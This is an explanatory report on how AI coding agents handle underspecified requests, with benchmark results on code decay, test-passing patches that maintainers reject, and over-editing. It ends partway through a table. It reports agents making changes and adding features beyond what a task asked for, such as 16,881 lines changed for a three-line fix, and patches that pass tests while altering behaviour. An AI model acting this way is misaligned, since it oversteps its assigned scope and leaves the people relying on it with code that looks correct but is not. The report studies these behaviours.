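# AI coding assistants and specifications: why generated software works but is unpolished, and what a better specification changes

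## How a coding assistant fills in what a request leaves out

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes or changes software in response to instructions in ordinary language. Early assistants completed the line a programmer was typing. Current ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are coding agents, in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code over many steps, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. Someone who cannot program can type a sentence and get a running program. In 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named the loosest form of this "vibe coding". *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes it as development in which the user states an intent and a generative system produces the working software.

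One sentence rarely settles everything a program needs. A request is underspecified when it leaves open a choice on which the result depends, so that the model has to make it. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, gives the example of a developer who types "Add photo sharing to my app." The app now needs a rule on file formats, a size limit, a place to keep the files and a rule on who may delete them, and the developer has supplied none of these. Piskala sets beside this request a short specification, meaning a written statement of what a program must do, must not do and must respect, which the agent gets before it writes code. It closes choices that an agent could otherwise have settled in several ways:

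| Choice | Results the short request allows | What the specification fixes |
|---|---|---|
| File formats | JPEG only, or any image file | JPEG or PNG |
| Size limit | None, or the default of some upload library | 10 MB |
| Storage | A folder on the server, or a database | Amazon's S3 cloud storage, under names that start with the user's ID |
| Who may delete | Any user, or only an administrator | Only the uploader |
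| Resizing | Keep the original, or compress it heavily | Longest side at most 1,024 pixels |

### From request to running program

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, describe the loop that a coding agent runs. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program. The harness, which is the software around the model, carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the turn ends. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, acting and verifying. If a user asks Claude Code to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Every result goes into the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. The context window also holds the user's request, the conversation so far, the files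 the agent has opened and any instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads when it starts work.

Within the loop, the model produces text, including code, piece by piece, favouring pieces that are likely given its training and the text already in the window. If the window contains an upload limit of 10 MB, code that enforces that limit is by far the most likely continuation. If it contains no limit, the model writes whatever similar upload code tends to have, which may be a 5 MB limit or no limit, and nothing in the process forces it to pause there. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) describes the same thing in website builders, where the model assumes a layout, a colour palette and some content because the first prompt is abstract. The user sometimes sees these assumptions.

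Existing code narrows the assistant's choices. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Claude Code's built-in instructions now tell the model to match the comments, naming and idiom of the surrounding code. A new project has no surrounding code, so the model's training and the platform determine more of what the request leaves out. When the builder leaves design choices open, *One Tool, One Taste?* calls the choices that result from the model and the platform's templates, component libraries and themes "production-stack defaults". The study does not separate the model's influence from the platform's.

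Models often guess unstated requirements correctly. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), left different subsets out of the prompts and checked the output against them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for formatting requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition. After a model update, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones. These percentages are a poor guide to current coding agents, because the study used models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and o3-mini generation and none of the tasks involved writing code. The general pattern is more likely to hold, which is that models tend to supply conventions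 most people want and miss conditions peculiar to one project. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that the same prompt in the same context can produce different code, so one good result doesn't guarantee the next.

### Why agents often do not ask

An agent could stop and ask the user about the choices a request leaves open, but product instructions have often discouraged this. The prompt recommended in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells the model to "make reasonable assumptions and complete a working version" when details are missing, and not to end its turn with questions unless it is truly blocked. OpenAI tuned the prompt on internal evaluations, partly for a bias towards action, and acknowledges that real use may call for more clarification. *Using GPT-6.2* warns developers that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra may instead propose a next step and wait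 when the user's intent is unclear. For those who want it to continue, OpenAI suggests a prompt telling it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, so developers can partly control how often an agent asks.

Ji and colleagues measured how often coding assistants ask the user a question. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository, ranging from fully explicit to vague. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked a question in 44.5% of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 in a harness called OpenCode asked in 1.7%. The rate depended on the harness as well as the model. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs under Codex and in 10.5% under OpenCode.

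The models asked questions steadily more often as the object of the instruction became less certain. The rise was not steady when the aim became vaguer, and Haiku's rate in Claude Code rose to 63.1% before falling to 49.6% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent facing several candidate branches can ask which one the user means, whereas a vague aim gives it nothing definite to ask about. The study tested smaller models on running operations rather than writing new programs, but a request like "add photo sharing" has the same vagueness of aim that drew questions less reliably.

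Answers from the user help an agent a good deal. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, but interacting with the user improved their performance on the incomplete ones by up to 74%. *CONTRA* (2026) notes that models left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions, while an earlier method that derives questions from disagreements between sample programs asks many needless ones. A missed question gets harder to fix with time, because later code builds on the wrong assumption. To get questions asked early in ambiguous tasks, OpenAI recommends using Codex's Plan mode, in which the agent can ask before it writes code, or telling Codex to interview the user first.

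### Too much, too elaborate, too ordinary, or missing

People who call generated software bloated or generic may have any of three faults in mind, and each needs a different remedy.

One result is features the user didn't request, as when the photo app comes back with albums, comments and a like button. The user can at least see these and object. Vague requests make such additions more likely, but some models are also prone to them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, add needless abstractions and build in flexibility nobody requested. The obvious defence is to set a clear limit on scope.

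Over-engineering is harder to spot because it lies in how the code is built, with abstractions, options or layers that the stated task does not need. For example, a photo app that will only ever use one storage service gets a general storage layer with interchangeable parts, but from the outside it behaves exactly as a simpler one would. Anthropic offers developers a sample instruction that rules out helper functions for one-time operations, error handling for situations that cannot arise, and designs for hypothetical future needs. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2 contains a similar warning, because helper functions and classes can make code harder to understand even when they add no new branches. OpenAI evidently thinks its current models still need the warning, though this does not show how often they over-engineer.

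An agent also borrows patterns, meaning libraries, layouts or designs that it uses because they are common in the material it learned from. The plainest examples are in web design. Anthropic writes that models default to generic patterns without guidance, and its sample prompt lists some to avoid, including the typefaces Inter and Roboto and purple gradients on white backgrounds. OpenAI's Codex prompt has nearly the same list. Anthropic also notes in its prompt that the model still tends to converge on other common choices, such as the typeface Space Grotesk. It seems that a ban can simply move the model to the next most likely option, while naming the typeface determines which one it uses. Still, common choices are often good ones. A popular library has had many users to find its bugs, and using it is a fault only if the project needed something else.

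A request can also leave out behaviour that the program needs. Piskala's specification says who may delete a photo but not who may see one, although the purpose of the request was sharing. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such omissions on 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A task counted as passed only if the program met every acceptance test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks when it had only the client's incomplete request and the accompanying files, 49% after questioning a simulated client, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same three conditions.

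Some of the failures at the bottom may come only from a mismatched interface. The tests call every program in an agreed way, which the agent learns partly from the client, so a program that behaves correctly but has the wrong interface would fail too. Real clients may also be less helpful than the simulated one, whose replies a second model checked for accuracy before the agent saw them. Neither point would close the gap between 6% and 75%. Luna also failed a quarter of the tasks when everything was stated, which shows that some software is hard to build however well the client describes it.

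### Working code and polished code

A test checks a program's behaviour by running it with some input and comparing the result with the expected one. Ordinary tests do not measure how long the code is, how many layers it has, whether it repeats a function that already exists in the project, or whether the next programmer can change it safely. Li and colleagues let agents choose the internal design, so they wanted tests that depended only on behaviour. To confirm that their tests were fair, they ran them on an alternative implementation of each program with equivalent behaviour, and all of the alternatives passed.

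Code can therefore work, in the sense that it passes its tests, and still be unpolished, meaning that it is larger than necessary, hard to change or inconsistent with the rest of the project. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes a case from a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. An agent's change removed part of an interface that the written requirements called for. The tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere in the compiler happened to catch the resulting error, but the missing interface would have hindered later development. Individual cases like this show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

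An agent that runs tests to check its work finds out immediately when behaviour is wrong, but those tests don't detect poor structure, so this checking does little to improve it. Researchers often judge the finished code with hidden tests, which neither the agent nor the developer saw while writing it. Hidden tests expose a program that works only on the visible examples, but they still test only behaviour. Someone has to read the code or measure it with other tools to judge its other qualities.

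### What a specification can fix

Most of Piskala's rules for the photo app are functional requirements, statements of behaviour the program must show. Anyone can check them without reading the code, for example by uploading a PNG file or trying to delete another person's picture. The choice of S3 storage is a structural constraint, a rule about how the code is built, and a user could not tell from the finished app whether the agent had followed it. Piskala recommends putting behaviour in the specification and technology in a separate plan, but the photo specification contains both, which suggests that they are hard to separate in practice.

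In the photo app, "Nobody except the uploader may delete a photo" is a negative requirement, which states what the program must not do. "Every stored photo has exactly one owner" is an invariant, a property that must hold in every valid run. An empty file is an edge case, an unusual or boundary input. If two photos have the same upload time, a tie-breaking rule determines which comes first in the list. "The app rejects an 11 MB photo" is an acceptance criterion, a checkable condition the work must meet to count as done.

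How much detail to write is a separate question. Piskala advises adding detail only where a reader could interpret a requirement in more than one way. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could fall by 19% as they put more requirements into one prompt, though they tested models from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026 Anthropic reported removing over 80% of Claude Code's built-in instructions for its newer models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It added that a detailed test suite or a function from another project can serve as the specification instead of prose.

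How far a better specification improves generated software is thus a question for experiment, and it breaks down into several smaller ones:

- Do small faults accumulate when an agent keeps extending a program it wrote itself?
- What makes an agent change things nobody mentioned, and why do different requests so often lead to the same languages, libraries and services?
- Does a more detailed specification produce better code when ordinary developers do the work, and which details does the result depend on most?
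- Do rules about architecture improve the structure of a program at the expense of its correctness?
- How far can a strict test suite take the place of a written description?
- Do specifications and instruction files go on helping once they live alongside the code, where someone has to keep them up to date?

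## What happens to code quality when agents extend their own programs

Most programs keep changing after the first version works, and each change builds on the existing code. An overlong function causes little trouble when an agent first writes it, but more once the agent has to build five features on top of it. Benchmarks for coding agents mostly missed this problem because they gave the agent one complete task and tested the result once.

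In March 2026, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues published *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. They later added newer models. "Slop" is slang for low-quality code in large amounts. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new specification and the folder as the agent left it, but not the earlier conversation, so the code is its only record of its earlier decisions.

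The specifications cover only what someone outside the program can observe, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. They name no internal functions, modules or layers. Agents never see the tests or their results. The problems would work in any programming language, but Orlanski and colleagues ran them only in Python because of the cost.

### One problem in five checkpoints

In the code_search problem, the agent writes a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool takes a folder and a file of rules, and prints one line per match, including its position. It handles only Python files, and each rule is either exact text or a regular expression (a compact notation for text patterns). The specification is precise about results. It fixes the order of the matches, starts line numbers at 1 and requires the tool to skip files it cannot decode.

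The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++ and lets a rule apply to some languages only. Text search works the same way in all three languages, so the tool needs little more than a longer list of file extensions. The third checkpoint is much harder, because rules may now contain placeholders. A pattern such as `print($X)` has to match any call to `print` with one argument, and the tool has to report what `$X` matched. If the same placeholder occurs twice, both places must contain the same text. Text search cannot do this reliably, so the tool needs to parse each file into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, using a different grammar for each language. The fourth checkpoint adds rules that select parts of the tree, along with fixes that rewrite the matching code. The fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

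Orlanski and colleagues point out that an agent that hardcodes language-specific logic at the start has to rewrite code at the second and fifth checkpoints, which an extensible parser interface would avoid. Yet the first specification mentions only Python and text search, so building a general parser interface then would be over-engineering. An agent can avoid both problems by starting simply and restructuring the program when a new requirement calls for it. In one solution, the agent kept adding branches instead. By the fifth checkpoint, a single function, `find_matches_in_file()`, had 117 lines, and one loop in it contained a branch for each kind of rule and each source of matches.

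### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. The calculation starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. Each function f then gets a "mass" that combines its complexity with its number of source lines of code (SLOC):

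mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) ÷ (total mass of all functions)

The square root keeps length from outweighing complexity. Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

Verbosity = (lines that a rule flags or that duplicate other code) ÷ (all lines of code)

The paper's version uses 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. It counts a line once even if several rules flag it.

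Take an invented photo program of 100 lines with four functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| handle_upload | 14 | 64 | 14 × 8 = 112 |
| resize_photo | 6 | 16 | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| delete_photo | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| list_photos | 2 | 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

Only `handle_upload` exceeds 10, so erosion is 112 ÷ 160 = 0.70. If the rules flag 18 lines, 20 lines are duplicates, and 8 lines are in both groups, then 18 + 20 − 8 = 30 lines count and verbosity is 0.30.

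Suppose the next specification asks for another file format, which requires six more decisions. If the agent adds them to `handle_upload`, that function might grow to a CC of 20 and 81 lines. Its mass becomes 180, and erosion rises to 180 ÷ 228, or 0.79. If the agent instead writes a separate 16-line function with a CC of 7, users get the same feature, but erosion falls to about 0.60. In a program this small, the cut-off can also make erosion change sharply. Splitting the original `handle_upload` into two functions with complexities of 7 and 8 would reduce erosion from 0.70 to zero. Orlanski and colleagues tried cut-offs of 8 and 12 and other ways of weighting length, and their main conclusions about the metric held.

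### Solve rates and decay

The benchmark has three ways of counting a solved checkpoint. Under the strict measure, the program must pass every test for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones. The isolated measure leaves out the earlier checkpoints' tests, and the core measure counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows. These are the results for a plain prompt that asks the agent to solve the specification and keep track of the libraries it needs:

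| Model | Strict % | Isolated % | Core % | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2 | 26.0 | 60.7 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7 | 23.5 | 62.8 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7 | 18.9 | 51.0 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7 | 21.9 | 56.1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7 | 20.9 | 67.3 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GLM 5.1 | 9.7 | 13.8 | 40.3 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
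| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | 17.3 | 57.7 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2 | 20.9 | 65.8 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.1 | 16.8 | 57.7 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Composer 2 | 6.1 | 16.3 | 52.6 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.1 | 13.8 | 53.1 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.6 | 9.7 | 39.8 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.3 Spark | 3.1 | 8.2 | 29.1 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 28.1 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

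No agent solved any of the 36 problems from beginning to end. Under the strict measure, one uncorrected mistake at the second checkpoint fails every checkpoint after it. The isolated rates are low partly because the hidden tests include edge cases that the agent has to infer. But the core pass rate, which depends only on behaviour stated in the specification, also fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. Missing detail in the specifications doesn't explain that drop, though later checkpoints may be harder. The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold over the same span.

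Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines, and the agent had replaced the library call with a hand-written loop. The loop handled seven options, each with the same pair of branches, and the agent never moved the repeated code into a helper function.

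Copying accounts for most of the growth in verbosity. Duplicated code increased by 96%, while the share of lines that broke one of the rules against wasteful code increased by only 0.3%.

### Comparison with human repositories

Human projects also get messier as they age, so Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, measuring each repository at up to 30 points in its history. Average verbosity was 0.44 for agent code and 0.19 for the repositories, and average erosion was 0.68 and 0.34. Only 18 of the repositories were more verbose than the average agent program.

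Agent code also got worse faster than code in the human repositories, with erosion growing about five times as fast per checkpoint and verbosity between six and seven times as fast. The share of projects that got worse differed less. Erosion rose in 77% of agent runs and 53% of human repositories, and verbosity rose in 75.5% of agent runs and 68% of human repositories.

The speeds of decay are harder to compare than the levels. A benchmark checkpoint adds a batch of features to a young program, while two sampled commits in an old repository may be separated by small repairs or by years of work. The repositories are also projects that people kept maintaining, which is less likely to happen with badly decayed ones.

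### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, asking for better code, with two prompts on three OpenAI models. The anti-slop prompt told the agent to group functions by purpose, keep the code clean and avoid "god functions", which do nearly everything. It also told the agent to minimise abnormal defensive checks, variables used only once, comments a human would not add, trivial wrappers, heavy nesting and large numbers of helper methods. The plan-first prompt contained most of the same style rules, and told the agent to plan first, write the simple solution, make sure it was correct and covered all edge cases, and then refactor, which means restructuring code without changing its behaviour. The agent received its prompt again at every checkpoint, so it had the instructions throughout.

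| Model | Prompt | Strict % | Core % | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 11.2 | 60.7 | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2 | 57.1 | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2 | 62.2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 10.7 | 62.8 | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2 | 61.2 | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7 | 63.3 | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
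| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 14.8 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2 | 63.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2 | 67.3 | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The first version of the program was much cleaner. The paper's abstract reports an initial reduction of up to a third in verbosity and erosion, but the body reports up to 34.8% for verbosity and up to 62.3% for erosion, so the abstract greatly understates the best result for erosion. The anti-slop prompt, a page of style advice, removed most of the gap in average levels between the human repositories and the code written by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Averaged over all checkpoints, it brought both models below the human mean erosion of 0.34 and close to the human verbosity of 0.19.

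The advice did little about the decay. On average, quality still worsened by 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with cleaner code than it started with. One possible reason is that, from the second checkpoint on, the anti-slop prompt also included the instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features/changes", which discourages the restructuring that an ageing program needs. But the plan-first prompt included an instruction to refactor every time, and it did not stop the decay either.

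Both prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint, by 12.1% on average. The strict solve rate fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt. GPT-5.5 solved 18 checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt and 29 without it, while GPT-5.3 Codex solved 22 either way. The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper lists only one run for each of these combinations of model and prompt, and one early error can make several checkpoints fail under the strict measure. But in the core results, the plan-first prompt did slightly better than the plain one on all three models.

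### Do the metrics measure what maintainers care about?

Erosion and verbosity are stand-ins for how difficult the next change will be, which is harder to measure, but they are weak predictors. Across the benchmark, the correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint was -0.018, practically zero, and the correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.167. The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of -0.212 and 0.502. These results don't settle whether erosion makes code harder for people to change, because an agent that reads a whole file in seconds may have less trouble with a 240-line function than a person does.

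Some well-run projects also score badly. The machine-learning library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.451, above the average for agents, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Scikit-learn, another mature library, has a very low verbosity of 0.094 but an erosion of 0.407.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers judge AI-written patches. Five models had written the patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 of these patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68% to allow for disagreement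 between reviewers. After this correction, approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automated test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as bad style or a failure to follow the project's standards. They rejected others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. The Decoder, an AI news site, stressed that many rejections were for such functional errors. So even as evidence that software works, passing tests is weaker than it looks. METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers revise their patches after review, and that better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so models were already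 getting better at this in 2025.

METR did not calculate erosion or verbosity, and its patches were too small for a program to decay. The human ones changed about 17 lines on average. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied whole projects, using 806 GitHub repositories that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file and compared the change in each repository with the change over the same months in 1,380 similar repositories that showed no sign of adopting Cursor.

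Adopting projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. The number of lines added is a doubtful measure of speed, since a verbose agent scores well on it, and the number of commits hardly changed. Code complexity rose by 41.6% and warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30.3%, and both stayed up. The comparison adjusted for project size, so larger programs alone don't explain these increases. A further analysis by He and colleagues found that more warnings and more complexity led to slower development later.

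The Cursor study's findings on complexity match the benchmark's, even though people in these projects could review and correct the agent's work. The match is weaker for copying, because the 7% rise in the share of duplicated lines was not statistically significant. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its agent was new. A configuration file also doesn't show how much the developers used the tool, and the comparison projects may have used other AI assistants.

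Neither SlopCodeBench metric would detect some of the faults an experienced programmer sees. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes using an agent to add support for the code-hosting service GitLab to CCMenu, a Mac program that already worked with GitHub. Requests to either service may include an access token, and the existing code marked the token as optional. The agent's new functions made it compulsory, which later caused an error. Given the error message, the agent passed an empty string wherever there was no token. The program worked, but all code that called these functions now had to use an empty string to mean "no token". The proper repair was to mark the token as optional by adding a question mark to the function's declaration.

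An agent also proposed a cache that the program did not need, and rebuilt web addresses in several places instead of calling the existing functions. Some of the copies lacked a testing option that the originals had. A tool that counts duplicate code might catch the copies, but a complexity measure would probably miss a change in what an empty string means, because the change adds almost no complexity. Doernenburg calls the account an anecdote. It covers two attempts, one with Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the editor Windsurf and a later one with Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. The later code was better, though "by no means high quality", and good enough for Doernenburg to start using the tool regularly.

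### Newer models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a public leaderboard for the same 196 checkpoints, had results for several newer models by November 2026. The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Effort | Strict % | Core % | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3 | 69.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
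| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8 | 66.3 | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3 | 70.9 | 0.66 | 0.38 | $3.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3 | 74.0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3 | 72.5 | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8 | 71.9 | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |

The best strict score rose only from 14.8% to 16.3%. Verbosity improved much more, and GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting scored below the human average of 0.19. But Snorkel AI describes a longer list of rules than the paper's, so the two figures may not be fully comparable. Erosion remained above the human average in all six runs. With more effort, Opus 5.5 wrote considerably less eroded code, but it cost four times as much and solved slightly fewer checkpoints. GPT-5.5 with the anti-slop prompt had an erosion of 0.21, lower than any run in this table, so the prompt's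 wording could still matter more than the choice of model.

Tests on everyday work also find output that is mostly right but not yet acceptable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an October report on slightly older models, found that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A person would still have had to find and fix the remaining faults. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding, than on those that called for judgement. Deciding when a program needs restructuring also takes judgement, though Epoch's tasks did not test it.

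Agents can restructure a program well when that is the task. For Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), models rewrote the live collaboration system of a document editor called Proof, which kept crashing. Claude Fable 5 scored 91 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63, while two human reference solutions scored 89 and 96. This is only one task, but its stated goal was restructuring, whereas SlopCodeBench's specifications only require new behaviour. The one SlopCodeBench prompt that added refactoring left it until after the new feature worked, and that experiment did not include a separate checkpoint for restructuring alone.

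## Changes and features nobody asked for

The agents in SlopCodeBench restructured their programs too little, but agents can also change far more than a task requires. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source project in which an agent had to remove three lines of dead code to resolve an issue. The agent's changes ran to 16,881 lines in 89 files. In another project, an agent only had to raise a timeout to fix an unreliable test, but it added so much protective code that a reviewer told it to limit the changes to the "absolute minimum".

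These cases are extreme. To find out how common milder ones are, researchers usually compare an AI-generated patch with the fix a human developer wrote for the same issue.

### Longer than the human fix

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on coding agents neglects the people who have to work with them. As part of their evidence, they compared agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified with the human fixes. They used only patches that passed the tests, and excluded new files, test files and anything not written in Python from both the agents' patches and the human fixes. They called an agent's patch bloated if it was more than 1.5 times as long as the human one.

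More than 15% of each model's successful patches were bloated. The share tended to be higher for newer models, and a model's average ratio was only weakly related to how many tasks it solved. The method misses some excess code, because an agent can put an unnecessary layer in a separate file without raising the ratio.

Two small models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged why each longer patch was longer. They could give several reasons for one patch.

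| Reason | What it covers | Share of longer patches |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | The same fix in more code, for example with needless intermediate variables | About 60% |
| Scope creep | New behaviour, features or reformatting that the issue did not ask for | 50–65% |
| Overly defensive code | Checks and error handling that the human fix lacks | 20–30% |
| Excessive documentation | Comments that explain obvious code | 20–30% |
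| Over-engineering | New classes, options or layers that the fix does not need | About 10% |

Over-engineering is the rarest reason here, but the tasks are changes to existing programs, which offer fewer opportunities to add new layers than writing a program from scratch. The judges also looked for differences in behaviour, and both found at least one in 57% of the passing patches. Omissions were more common than unrelated changes in behaviour, even though the agents' patches tended to be longer. About 20% of patches lacked something the human fix provided, while more than 10% contained unrelated changes.

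### Bugs with a known smallest repair

A human fix is not necessarily the smallest one possible. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by planting the bugs themselves. They took 400 short Python functions that worked and changed one or two details in each, such as `<` to `<=`, so that the function failed its tests. Reversing the change repairs the function and never affects more than two lines. Zhu and colleagues call anything beyond that over-editing, and measure it as

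excess = d(model's repair, broken code) − d(known repair, broken code)

Here d is the number of tokens (names, operators, brackets and so on) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. An excess of zero means the repair is as small as the known one, and an excess of 0.2 means roughly that the model changed another fifth of the function.

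Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 91.8% of the functions with an average excess of 0.07, while GPT-5.5 repaired 80.8% with an excess of 0.30. Correct repairs evidently do not require large edits. In one function with a single wrong boundary, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Both this version and the one-line repair passed the same five tests.

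GPT-5.5 labelled the 530 most excessive working repairs from five models by category. Five models also labelled a sample independently and agreed well on most categories. In 64.2% of the repairs, the model added broad checks or fallbacks, and in 63.2% it solved the task from scratch instead of fixing the existing solution. It changed outputs or side effects in 34.7% and added features such as extra plotting in 23.6%.

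DeepSeek V3.2 added extra curves, a legend and a grid to a plot when the function that drew it needed only one number and one index corrected. While repairing a processor monitor that wrote one record per line, GPT-5.5 changed the output to a single JSON array. The tests still passed, but a program that reads the file line by line would probably fail.

### Refactorings mixed into bug fixes

Tian and colleagues studied one type of unrequested change, refactoring, in 3,691 patches that agents wrote for 128 issues in Java projects. The patches came from three agent frameworks and twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. Tian and colleagues counted any refactoring that a detection tool found in a patch as "tangled" with the real work, because none of the issues was mainly about refactoring.

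Human developers refactored more than the agents did. Of the human patches, 36.7% contained at least one refactoring, compared with 21.4% of the agents' patches. Human patches averaged 1.75 refactorings, compared with 0.66 for the agents' patches. Tian and colleagues' counts imply that agents refactored about 30% of the time on issues where the human had also refactored, and 17% of the time on the rest, which suggests that some of the refactoring was part of the task.

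However, the agents' patches had 58% lower odds of compiling if they contained a refactoring, after adjusting for task difficulty, model, framework and patch size. Refactoring had no clear association with whether a patch resolved the issue. Changes to whole methods (functions that belong to a class) were associated with worse results for both compiling and resolving the issue.

In one Java library, for example, an agent added a parameter to a method whose signature had to match its parent class, so the program no longer compiled. The 22 agent patches that resolved the issue left the old method unchanged and added a new one.

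### One patch, part by part

A patch for Gson, a library that converts Java objects to and from the data format JSON, shows how necessary and unnecessary changes can sit together. Programmers can attach a custom converter to their data with an annotation, a label in the code. The annotation has a setting called `nullSafe`, which determines whether Gson handles empty (null) values itself or leaves them to the converter. For some converters, Gson ignored the setting and always handled the empty values itself. The agent framework SWE-agent, running GPT-4o, produced this patch:

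| Change | Did the task need it? |
|---|---|
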